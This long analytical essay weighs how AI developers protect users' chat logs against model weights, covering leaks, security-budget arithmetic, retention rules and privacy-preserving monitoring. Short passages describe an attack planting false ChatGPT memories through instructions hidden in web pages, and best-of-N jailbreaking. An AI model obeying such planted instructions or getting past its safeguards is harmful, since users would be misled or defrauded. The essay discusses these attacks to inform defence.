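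Someone copying a model could still use material from a stolen chat database. Chat & Ask AI recorded which model each user had chosen, so a thief could have sorted the replies by model. If half of the 300 million messages were replies, the database held about 150 million exchanges, roughly nine times as many as Anthropic counted. Most would have been less useful, though, because distillers write prompts to draw out a particular skill, while ordinary users ask about recipes, emails and homework. A log of finished replies also lacks the hidden reasoning that the July campaign was trying to extract.

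For a leading developer, large logs of coding and research work could move user data from fourth to third in the commercial ranking, level with code. They could move it from fifth to fourth at most in the safety ranking, because someone trying to copy the model can get better material by opening accounts. Stolen logs would become more valuable if developers learned to block those accounts reliably.

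### Dangerous answers in the logs

Chat logs can also record dangerous technical help. Enterprise Security Tech reported that users of Chat & Ask AI had asked about hacking techniques and making illegal drugs. Those questions don't show whether the replies would have helped anyone commit a crime.

A reply that is useful to a thief would matter to the safety ranking because the thief could read it without getting past the model's safeguards. The most hazardous logs probably come from conversations in which the safeguards failed or the developer had relaxed them for vetted specialists. A security team's chats, for example, might describe a software flaw that the manufacturer hasn't yet fixed. But the thief gets only existing answers to someone else's questions, while someone with stolen weights can ask follow-up questions, correct mistakes and start on a different project.

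Misuse monitoring concentrates the hazard by gathering flagged conversations into a queue for staff to review. A thief who copied the queue wouldn't have to search through millions of harmless chats. The queue and the specialists' logs could reasonably rank third for safety, level with code, while ordinary logs stay fifth. The queue is also highly sensitive for privacy, because it may include conversations with people who wrote about suicide and people whom a classifier flagged by mistake.

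### Passwords, source code and official secrets

Some leaked records are dangerous because they give access to other systems. A ChatGPT user found strangers' conversations in his chat history, and The Decoder reported that they included usernames and passwords, apparently for a support system used by employees of a prescription-drug portal. Such a password could expose many more people than those mentioned in the chat. OpenAI later blamed the incident on a hijacked account.

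Access tokens, which show a service that a user has already logged in, create a similar risk. The app maker Vyro AI left some in exposed logs, and Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* warned that thieves could use them to take over accounts and read private chats. The service can cancel the tokens once it discovers the leak, but a thief may already have read the chats by then.

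Businesses also put secrets into chats. In 2023, Samsung employees entered source code and internal meeting notes into ChatGPT three times within a month. Dataconomy reported that drafts of confidential contracts for named companies were among the ChatGPT conversations that users had made searchable. For a developer that sells mainly to companies, such material can raise user data from fourth to second in the commercial ranking.

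A developer's own engineers may also use its assistant. If one asks it to debug an unpublished training method, the chat log contains an algorithmic insight and should rank second for both commerce and safety, as other algorithmic insights do. The 302.ai files included documents on language-model research, so this kind of material ends up in user data.

Government secrets could raise user data's place in the safety ranking more than anything else users share. An official's chats might reveal a negotiating position, and a weapons scientist's might contain design work that helps another state build a weapon. Logs of that design work could rank second, alongside algorithmic insights, though none of the six incidents is known to have exposed anything similar. A developer can identify accounts that a defence ministry buys and protect them separately, but it will find it much harder to spot an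 official who uses a personal account.

### Changing what an assistant remembers

An attacker who can alter a memory store may do more harm than one who only reads it, and altering it doesn't always require breaking into the database. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a web page or document could plant false entries in ChatGPT's memory that affected later conversations.

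The damage to one person depends on what the assistant can do. A false entry about a landlord's bank details is a nuisance if the assistant only drafts letters, but it could cost the user a month's rent if the assistant makes payments. The user may never notice the false entry, because people seldom reread what an assistant has stored about them.

An intruder with write access to the whole database could add the same entry to millions of memory stores, for instance to steer people towards a fraudulent investment or away from voting. Sabotage on that scale matters for the safety ranking. An altered memory takes effect in the next conversation, whereas poisoned training data, which ranks fourth for safety, has to survive training and testing before it affects anyone. Write access to all the memory stores should therefore rank at least fourth, and perhaps third if the assistants can act on users'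 behalf. Read access can stay fifth. A developer can repair the stores from a backup if it notices the change and knows when it began.

### How does this compare with stolen weights?

A leak of user data harms people individually, but the total harm could be large. If one in a thousand of Chat & Ask AI's 25 million affected users suffered serious harm, such as blackmail or the loss of a job, that would be 25,000 people. This rate is invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real one.

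Many thieves would use stolen model weights to save money or catch up with a competitor, which would harm the developer but few other people. A small number might use them to attack people with no connection to the developer. Someone who believes a model could substantially help to cause mass deaths has good reason to rank its weights above any chat database. If the model is weaker, or its weights are already public, the chats may well deserve more protection than the weights.

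The theft of model weights or user data can't be fully reversed, because nobody can recall a copied file. Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, although they keep whatever dangerous capability they had. Leaked user data varies much more in how long it can cause harm. A bank can replace a card within days, and a leaked password becomes useless once its owner changes it everywhere. But a diagnosis may remain sensitive for the rest of a person's life, and a family that learns about an affair can't forget it.

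A developer bears much of the commercial loss if its model weights are stolen, so it has a strong reason to protect them even without a law. But most of the harm from leaked chats falls on users and the people they describe, who didn't choose the security measures and usually can't inspect them. Fines and compensation shift some of that loss to the developer, but only if it discovers the leak and someone can establish what happened.

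### Which thefts are missing from the record?

Most publicly known leaks are ones that researchers found or companies disclosed. Some researchers look for leaks by scanning the internet for open databases, so the public record probably overrepresents that kind of leak. A foreign intelligence service that copied an official's chats would have strong reasons to keep it secret, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such theft is rare.

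Even Codeway, which makes Chat & Ask AI, may not know whether anyone else copied the data, which Hackread pointed out is hard to tell. Codeway reportedly fixed the fault within hours of Harry's warning, but the database may have been open for a long time before that. Finding no evidence of access is reassuring only if the company kept records that would have shown it. Victims who receive a convincing scam email also seldom learn which leak supplied the details.

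Leaks from AI services are harder to confirm because a chatbot can invent a realistic medical record. Whoever assesses a reported leak has to work out whether the details belong to a real person or the model made them up. In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, Uzonyi (2026) gave his own account of reporting a fault that exposed other users' information. OpenAI's bug-bounty programme reopened his report, accepted it as a top-priority fault and paid him $2,000. Staff could dismiss other real leaks as invented answers.

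The record is also a poor guide to how often thieves take user data compared with weights. The GDPR requires companies to report many leaks of personal data, but not the theft of a model that contains none. Outside researchers can find an open chat database, but they may not see a stolen weights file on the thief's own servers.

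## How does each reason divide a security budget?

A developer that has ranked its assets still has to decide how much to spend on protecting each. A standard economic model for that decision comes from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adapts it to attacks that arrive in bursts.

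### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model describes a company deciding how much more to spend on securing one set of information, such as a customer list. The company makes three estimates. The threat probability, t, is the chance that someone attacks. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds against the defences already in place. The loss, λ, is the money a breach would cost the company. Gordon and Loeb write L for t times λ, so the expected loss without further spending is vL. If a company puts the chance of an attack at 50%, the chance of success at 40% and the cost of a breach at $500 million, its expected loss is $100 million.

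The company then spends an amount z on extra security, which lowers the breach probability from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces this probability by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. The company should choose the z that makes the remaining expected loss plus the spending as small as possible:

S(z, v)L + z

This total is lowest when the last dollar spent reduces expected loss by one dollar, because each earlier dollar reduces it by more than a dollar and each later one by less.

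Gordon and Loeb later wrote a practical guide with Lei Zhou, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), in which an imaginary maker of household appliances applies the rule a million dollars at a time. The company sorts its databases into 20 groups by value and vulnerability, then checks whether spending another million on each group would save more than a million. No group gets more than $4 million. The groups with the highest chance of a breach, 80%, get less than some with a 60% chance, because the guide assumes that the first few million remove most of the risk from very exposed data.

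### The 37% ceiling

The model is best known for the result that the best amount to spend on extra security never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. A company with an expected loss of $100 million should therefore spend at most $37 million, and usually much less.

Gordon and Loeb proved this for two classes of function. In the first, the breach probability is

S = v/(αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how productive the spending is, and β is at least 1. The ceiling for this class depends on β. It is 25% of the expected loss when β is 1 and about 30% when β is 2, and it approaches 37% as β grows. In the second class,

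S = v^(αz + 1)

so every extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same percentage. Here the best spending can reach 37% but not pass it.

The mathematicians Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently extended the result to every function that is log-convex in spending, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). Log-convex means that the percentage by which each extra dollar reduces the function's value never grows as spending rises. Both original classes meet this condition.

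Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed other functions that exceed the ceiling. Some satisfy all the original assumptions but make it worthwhile to spend almost 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one smoothness condition, the figure came close to 100%. In all his examples, some finite sum would remove nearly all of the threat. Where the figure is almost 50%, it pays to spend about half of that sum, which leaves about a quarter of the original vulnerability. It pays to keep spending until the threat is almost gone only where the figure is close to 100%. He also saw no reason to assume that either of the original classes of function describes a real defence. The 37% figure is a good reason to question a vendor who wants a company to spend most of its expected loss, but a developer can't use it to set a budget.

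### Whose losses does the company count?

Gordon and Loeb define λ as the loss to the company. If a user's diagnosis leaks, her distress counts only if she cancels her subscription or sues. λ excludes harm to people whom a criminal attacks using stolen weights, unless the company has to pay for it.

Data-protection law leads a company to count some of its users' losses when it divides its security budget, because fines and compensation claims make it pay for part of the harm. However, a fine needn't match what the victims suffered.

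Privacy law has no close equivalent for stolen weights. Some newer laws address how developers secure weights, but a developer would rarely have to compensate strangers for what a thief did with a model. *Investing in Cybersecurity* covers such cases by adding the company's own costs to those that a breach imposes on other organisations and individuals. A company that spends according to this total pays for protection that mostly benefits others.

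Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains an example of the resulting gap. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but itself promises only protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 standard. The security part of that standard is meant to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

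### A worked budget

The following figures are invented and in millions of dollars. A developer has two assets to protect, its conversation logs and its model weights, and in both cases spending z lowers the breach probability to

v/(0.5z + 1)

This breach probability function belongs to the first Gordon-Loeb class, with α = 0.5 and β = 1. Spending 2 halves the breach probability, spending 8 cuts it to a fifth of its original value, and spending 18 cuts it to a tenth.

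The expected loss, vL, is 20 for the logs and 100 for the weights on commercial grounds alone. Legal liability for the users' data raises the figure for the logs to 100. If the developer also counts harm to outsiders, the figure for the weights rises to 1,000. The table gives the best division of a fixed budget of 24.3 and the amounts the developer would choose with no spending limit.

| Losses counted | Expected loss: logs, weights | Fixed budget: logs, weights | Free budget: logs, weights |
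|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial only | 20, 100 | 6.7, 17.5 | 4.3, 12.1 |
| Plus privacy liability | 100, 100 | 12.1, 12.1 | 12.1, 12.1 |
| Plus harm to outsiders | 100, 1,000 | 4.8, 19.5 | 12.1, 42.7 |

The amounts are rounded, so some pairs don't add up exactly to 24.3.

On commercial grounds, the first million spent on weights reduces expected loss by 33.3, the second by 16.7, the third by 10 and the fourth by 6.7. The first million spent on logs also saves 6.7, so the developer spends its first three million on weights and divides the rest between the two. Once it counts privacy liability, the first million spent on logs saves 33.3, the same as the first million spent on weights, and neither asset has priority.

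Counting harm to outsiders cuts the budget for the logs to 4.8, less than they got when the developer ignored privacy law. On these figures the shift is still worth making, because compared with an even split it raises the expected loss from the logs from 14 to 29 but lowers the expected loss from the weights from 141 to 93. But users bear the extra 15, and Article 32 gives them a claim to adequate security that doesn't depend on how dangerous the developer's models are. If 4.8 is too little for the risk to users, the developer can't justify it by what it spent on the weights.

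### Where the splits come from

Let A be the expected loss from the logs before extra spending and B the expected loss from the weights, and let a and b be the amounts spent on each. The developer wants to minimise

A/(0.5a + 1) + B/(0.5b + 1)

while a and b together use up the budget. If the last dollar spent on weights saved more than the last dollar spent on logs, the developer could do better by moving a dollar across. At the best split, therefore, the two dollars save the same amount. Differentiating each term gives those savings:

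0.5A/(0.5a + 1)² = 0.5B/(0.5b + 1)²

Cancelling the 0.5 and taking square roots leaves

(0.5a + 1)/(0.5b + 1) = √(A/B)

Spending divides the breach probability by 0.5a + 1, which can be called the protection factor. Protection factors should be proportional to the square roots of the expected losses, so an asset with four times the expected loss should have twice the protection factor.

Each asset's factor is 1 plus half the spending on it. The budget is 24.28 before rounding, so the two factors add up to 0.5 × 24.28 + 2, or 14.14. The ratio between the factors is the square root of the ratio between the expected losses. In the commercial case, the weights have five times the expected loss of the logs, so the ratio is 1 to 2.24 and the factors are 4.37 for the logs and 9.77 for the weights. This gives spending of 6.7 on the logs and 17.5 on the weights. When both losses are 100, the budget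 is split equally. When the weights' loss is ten times that of the logs, the ratio is 1 to 3.16, and spending is 4.8 on the logs and 19.5 on the weights.

The square root makes the split fairly insensitive to bad estimates, which helps because nobody can put a reliable figure on the harm from stolen weights. But the square root results from setting β to 1. With β at 2, the rule uses cube roots, which bring the two protection factors closer together. In the second Gordon-Loeb class, if both assets are equally vulnerable and respond equally to spending, the difference between the two amounts depends on the logarithm of A/B.

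### What happens if the budget can grow?

With no cap, the developer spends on each asset until the last dollar saves a dollar. For the function used here, that gives

z = 2(√(0.5vL) − 1)

Each asset's spending now depends only on its own expected loss. Privacy liability raises spending on logs from 4.3 to 12.1 and leaves spending on weights at 12.1. The developer spends 7.8 more in total, and the weights are as safe as before.

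The conflict between privacy and protecting the weights therefore comes from the cap. On commercial grounds alone, the developer would spend only 16.5 in total, so the commercial split of 24.3 applies only if the board has granted that sum and the security team spends all of it. If the board capped the total at 16.5, the conflict would be sharper. Privacy liability would then push spending to 8.2 on each asset, taking 3.9 from the weights and raising their expected loss from 14.1 to 19.5.

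Harm to outsiders has a much larger effect on a free budget. The developer would spend 42.7 on weights and 54.9 altogether, more than three times the commercial total. A company that considered only its own losses would not spend that much.

The formula also sets the best extra spending at zero for any asset whose expected loss is 2 or less. A memory store whose theft would cost the developer 1.5 in lost customers would get nothing on commercial grounds. If legal liability raised its expected loss to 10, the store would get 2.5.

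### Controls that protect more than one asset

The worked budget assumes that every dollar goes to either logs or weights. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that they hadn't modelled investments that protect several sets of information at once, but much security work does this. If staff must sign in with a physical key, a thief who has stolen a password can't reach the chat database or the weights. Patching a laptop also helps protect both.

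Even standards written for weights consist largely of general security measures. The ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 was meant to protect weights from theft. It included encryption, access management, software supply chain checks, patching of staff devices and log management. Another item was minimising and monitoring access to the weights themselves.

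The model can handle a shared control by adding the losses it prevents. The worked budget gives each asset separate defences. If every control instead protected both assets equally, the combined expected loss with privacy liability would be 200, and the best spending would be 18. That is less than the 24.3 needed for separate defences, but it divides both breach probabilities by 10 instead of 7. Without privacy liability, the combined loss would be 120, and the developer would spend only 13.5. The extra spending prompted by privacy liability would therefore also protect the weights.

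A real developer is somewhere between these extremes, because some controls, most clearly limits on outbound traffic, protect only one asset. If the weights take up two terabytes and a developer limits traffic out of the protected network to one megabyte per second, copying the weights would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Copying a ten-kilobyte chat would take a hundredth of a second, and copying the memory stores of a million users, at four kilobytes each, would take a little over an hour. The developer could therefore spend its whole budget on tightening that limit and protect almost no users.

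Other measures, such as deleting old chats, replacing names with codes and stopping support agents from searching conversations, reduce the harm to users from a leak but don't make the weights harder to steal.

A developer should therefore fund shared controls first, based on the total losses they prevent, and apply the square-root rule only to the remaining budget. That remainder might be small at a company that still lacks basic access controls. It grows as the company approaches SL5, where the extra measures become more specialised.

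### Money isn't always the limit

Even a developer that can raise billions of dollars is limited in how much security work it can do. Specialists who can design an isolated network for weights or rebuild access to a chat database are harder to get than money, and new staff take months to learn a company's systems. A larger security budget therefore doesn't immediately add experienced engineering time.

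The same arithmetic applies to engineers' time as to dollars if each extra hour brings less improvement than the one before. A rich developer can still be in the fixed-budget case if it can't quickly change the size of its team. Time spent securing the chat database then leaves less time for securing the weights.

AI may loosen this limit. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced an internal security sprint in which its teams and researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. If models take over much of the testing and repair, computing power could become the scarcer resource. People would still have to decide who may read what, and persuade colleagues to accept slower access to their own work.

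### Other places where the model fails

Gordon and Loeb treat spending as smooth, so that a slightly larger budget always buys slightly more security. But a network cut off from the internet adds no security until it is complete. Suppose one costs 40, and the developer has already spent 12.1 on protecting its weights. If the developer counts only commercial losses, the remaining expected loss is 14.1, so the network would cost more than it could save. If it also counts harm to outsiders, the remaining expected loss is 141, and the network is worth building if it prevents a third of that. Counting outside harm can therefore change which defences a developer considers, as well as how much it spends on those it already has.

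Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company cares only about average losses, and they excluded catastrophic losses and national or public assets because that assumption is unrealistic for them. In the worked budget, if the expected loss from stolen weights rose above about $17 billion, the square-root rule would give the weights the whole budget and the logs nothing. Someone who thinks an AI model could help to kill millions of people could reach that figure even if they considered this very unlikely. That result wouldn't show that the users deserve no protection, because Gordon and Loeb's model wasn't designed for catastrophic losses.

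The model also assumes that a company can change only the chance of a breach, not the size of the loss. For user data, a company can often reduce the loss more cheaply by keeping less. If a developer deletes half its chat logs, and this halves the expected loss from 100 to 50, the best amount to spend on protecting the logs falls from 12.1 to 8 and the remaining expected loss falls from 14.1 to 10. The deletion is worth 8.3 to the developer, minus any value the deleted logs had. The developer can also erase the weights of retired models, but it needs the current ones to run its service.

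A developer that can prove its security was appropriate has a strong defence against legal liability. Suppose regulators would regard spending of 10 on the logs as adequate. The developer would then have a reason to spend exactly 10, because another dollar would reduce only its commercial loss, for which 4.3 was already enough. Users would still face some expected harm at that level of spending.

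A manager could even use the model to argue for neglecting chat logs. In the second Gordon-Loeb class, optimal spending rises with vulnerability and then falls, because very exposed information becomes too expensive to protect. In one example, a company spends only on information whose vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. Chat logs are unusually exposed because users must be able to open them from any phone. Purely commercial reasoning might therefore justify leaving them unprotected, but Article 32 forbids that.

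### What developers are known to spend

There is little public evidence about real security budgets. One figure comes from *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that in August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive at OpenAI, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. The figure rests on that single anonymous source, and nobody has published how many engineers were moved or how long they would stay.

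If the report is right, OpenAI gained much of its extra security by delaying product work. The report describes years of tension over that trade-off. Five people said that employees had raised concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in its security programme and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

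The weaknesses the employees described mainly concerned code and algorithmic insights. Anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and that the main one doesn't contain the model weights. These accounts don't show how much time the engineers spent protecting users' conversations. Better controls on staff accounts would help protect all of these assets, but splitting up a code repository would do little to protect a chat database.

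In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that meeting the ASL-3 standard would require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to do security or "security-adjacent" work. At a company of 4,000 people, that would be 200 to 400. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic put the standard into effect that month with the release of its model Claude Opus 4. The number of people actually doing the work could differ from the forecast, and "security-adjacent" could include engineers who spend most of their time on something else.

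Although Anthropic wrote the standard to protect model weights, the 5-10% also covers work that protects other assets. Someone who maintains the login system counts towards it, for example, and that work protects chat logs as well as weights. Staff who handle deletion requests or decide how long to keep conversations might not count, since their work doesn't help prevent model theft.

No leading developer appears to publish how it divides its security spending or staff by asset. Some of this secrecy is legitimate because a detailed budget would show attackers which defences were weak. Anthropic withholds parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, although its board and all full-time employees can read the full version. But if a developer disclosed only that it spent a fifth of its asset-specific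 security budget on user data, attackers would learn little about how to get in, and regulators and customers could ask whether that was enough.

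## Who inside the company may read user data?

Security spending keeps outsiders away from user data, but a company must also decide which of its staff may read a conversation, what they may use it for and when to delete it. Here too, the commercial, safety and privacy reasons for protecting the data support different answers.

The user who uploaded a blood-test result has the most privacy if the developer deletes the chat as soon as she is done with it and nobody else reads it. Data minimisation and storage limits also favour this. A safety team would rather keep the chat for a while, because it can't tell in advance which conversations will be part of an attack. The team training the next model might want it for years, since real questions are better training material than invented ones. Encryption doesn't resolve this conflict, because both teams work for the company that holds the key.

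### How long three companies keep a chat

The table compares the terms in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Most of the business terms come from separate pages.

| Kind of data | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini app) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit, but the user can delete them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
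| Deleted chats | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and copies already separated from the account | Erased from storage within 30 days, with similar exceptions | Chats that a person has reviewed stay for up to 3 years |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans, unless flagged | 72 hours |
| Flagged chats | Longer if security requires it; no stated maximum | Up to 2 years, and the classifier's scores up to 7 years | Longer if abuse prevention requires it; up to 3 years after human review |
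| Chats used for training | Copies separated from the account can outlast deletion; no stated maximum | Up to 5 years without identifying details, if the user allows training | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats |
| Business accounts | Eligible API customers can have zero retention | 30 days for the API; zero retention by agreement, with limits for the newest models | The employer's administrator controls retention |

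Zero retention means that the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the reply once it has processed a request.

The default retention period largely determines how much a thief could take. If someone chats at a steady rate, an 18-month store holds about 18 times as many of their conversations as a 30-day one. A ChatGPT history keeps growing until the user deletes chats, though many users want to keep theirs because they go back to old chats.

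Deleting a chat can also remove less than the user expects. A blood test saved to ChatGPT's Library, for example, stays there after the user deletes the conversation about it. Google keeps chats that a reviewer has already seen, even if the user deletes them. Anthropic won't use a deleted chat in future training, but can't remove it from models it has already trained. If a user gives a response a thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the related data for five years. The same period applies to business customers, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*

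Anthropic's seven-year limit for keeping classifier scores is the longest in the table. A score reveals much less than a conversation, but it records that software judged someone's chat to break the rules, possibly wrongly. Keeping it could help to recognise a repeat offender. It is harder to see why a score should be kept that long if a reviewer has cleared the person.

### Why the newest models come with longer retention

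On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention from business customers who wanted its most capable models, including those who already had zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse is hard to detect by checking one request at a time. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each may look unremarkable on its own, so detecting the attack requires examining the series. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be even harder to spot, because the attacker may spread the work over many sessions and accounts.

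This is a good argument for storing some conversations but a weaker one for any particular number of days, since a patient attacker can spread a campaign over three months. Anthropic would catch more of those attackers if it kept conversations longer, but it would also expose more innocent conversations to thieves, courts and curious employees. Anthropic would need to know how many attacks each period revealed to choose between 10, 30 and 90 days based on evidence, and it hasn't published those figures with the policy.

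Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* covered a report that large companies were limiting their use of advanced models to protect customers' intellectual property. Forlini (2026) wrote in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that more companies were turning to open models to control their data.

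Developers don't always have a commercial interest in keeping data. A developer gains from training on consumers' chats, but it can lose a bank's business by storing the bank's chats. As a partial concession, Anthropic offers eligible organisations temporary zero data retention on three of the restricted models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for their own internal applications, according to its *Covered Models*.

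### Contractors who read chats

Developers also pay people to read conversations and judge the replies, because those judgements help train models to give better answers. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to do this with real ChatGPT conversations, in a project internally called Project Lily. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the contractors don't see usernames, but above the prompt they can see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes indicates what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live.

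The summary undoes much of the benefit of hiding the username, because a few remembered facts can identify someone. OpenAI says it first removes personal information with Privacy Filter, the same software it used on the images that its agents later posted online. According to its documentation, the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer until after the story came out, when it pointed to a help page. Under *EDPS v SRB*, OpenAI had to tell users about these readers when it collected their chats. The GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients, so OpenAI doesn't have to list its contractors, but a help page that users have to look for may not be enough.

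Other developers use human reviewers. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside firms. Turning off the Keep Activity setting stops future chats from going to reviewers for product improvement, but people may still read them for safety. Anthropic told reporters that it removes account identifiers before using human review for users who switch on the training setting. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits what contractors see, but allows those on AI personalisation projects to access certain personal information.

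A developer could instead pay people to hold conversations that they know strangers will read. This would remove most of the privacy problem, but the conversations would be less realistic, since few people on a paid assignment would ask about their own debts or a lump they had just found. Asking real users for permission to read each chat would be a compromise, but the sample would be smaller and less typical.

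### The Irish regulator's limit on training

Users increasingly let AI agents into their email and messaging accounts, which also contain other people's messages. On 4 December 2026 Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their agents could reach. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) doesn't name the companies. The commission is their lead EU regulator, so other national authorities work with it on cross-border cases.

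The commission's main concern was intrusion into the private lives of users and of the people who write to them. Someone who messages a friend may not know that the friend's agent will read the message, and has no setting to prevent it. The commission stated that training on private communications doesn't comply with the GDPR. Companies may train on special categories of data, such as health data, only in full compliance with the regulation, and several committed not to use such data at all.

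These are commitments, not a formal decision with a fine, although the commission said it would take further action where necessary. They cover only training. An agent may still read a message to answer it, and the statement leaves open how long a developer may keep that message to check for misuse. It also doesn't cover a user who copies the same email into an ordinary chat. A developer that removed agent-collected messages from its training data but kept pasted ones would protect the sender very unevenly.

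### Letting software read first

No company could have people read every chat, so classifiers scan them and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers. How much the reviewers have to read depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose a service handles 100 million chats a day, of which 1,000 are seriously harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers would receive 900 harmful chats and about 100,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but false alarms typically outnumber real cases when harmful chats are rare.

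A second automated check can reduce the number of flagged conversations that people read. If it clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the harmful chats, people read about 5,800 conversations instead of 100,900 and miss another 90 harmful ones. Automated review can therefore spare nearly all innocent users a human reader, but a developer has to decide how many harmful chats it is willing to miss.

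A company can answer some questions about how people use its model without anyone reading a particular person's chat. Anthropic built a system called Clio, described in a 2024 paper, to learn what people use its model Claude for. Claude summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries into clusters, and Claude writes a title and description for each. Clio discards clusters that come from too few people, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them. The analyst might learn that several thousand people asked about blood tests, but not what any of them uploaded.

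Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That figure doesn't measure whether private details get through. The privacy safeguards rely heavily on Claude checking its own summaries, so Claude could miss a private detail when writing a summary and miss it again when checking.

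Aggregate analysis can also miss the cases that matter most for safety. Clio's minimum cluster size protects the privacy of someone with a rare illness, but it would also hide a lone person with an unusual plan for a weapon. Clio can show that a kind of abuse is spreading, but to stop a particular account, someone still has to trace the cluster back to that account's conversations.

### Monitoring without the provider's staff

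OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to monitor business customers across many requests without having their own staff read anything. OpenAI announced its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), software looks for patterns across conversations, which stay on the customer's own infrastructure or, under a planned option, on OpenAI's, with encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but no text, and the customer can choose to share more if it wants to appeal.

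Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of them. Alerts go to the customer's security team and contain no prompts or replies, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The team can then look up the conversations in its own records. Anthropic doesn't use the data to train its models or classifiers.

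Both designs work well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a hospital's stolen credentials to plan an attack, the hospital wants to know and has staff who may lawfully read the records. The designs are less convincing when the customer is the attacker, because the customer then holds the evidence and has a motive to explain it away. OpenAI can still suspend an account after an alert, but it has to rely on a label without being able to read the data behind it. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting eligibility and keeping its real-time classifiers running on all traffic.

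Neither company's announcement includes rates of missed attacks or false alarms. By not training classifiers on the data, Anthropic also gives up one way to improve the system. A provider that reads flagged chats can find out why its classifier made a mistake and correct it, but under this arrangement the provider depends on customers to report mistakes.

Human reviewers still see some content. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps flagged images for manual review, even for zero-retention customers. The scheme also leaves out consumers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone asking ChatGPT about her own loan therefore can't get the terms that let a bank keep OpenAI's staff from reading its chats about loan contracts.

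### Hardware that hides the chat

Zero retention limits what a provider stores, but the provider's servers still handle readable text while the model computes a reply. An engineer with enough access could in principle copy that text. Confidential computing removes much of this risk because the processor encrypts the memory it is using and isolates it from the rest of the machine, including from the administrators who run it.

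Users need a way to check that the remote computer is such a machine. When the sealed environment starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. The user's device verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version, a step called remote attestation. If both checks pass, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed environment can open it, then sends it. The model computes the reply inside the environment, and the reply is encrypted before it leaves.

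Apple, Google and Meta already run systems like this, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. OpenAI began testing its own, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. The company was adding capacity for a wider release but had not announced a date (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*) or a price (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能*).

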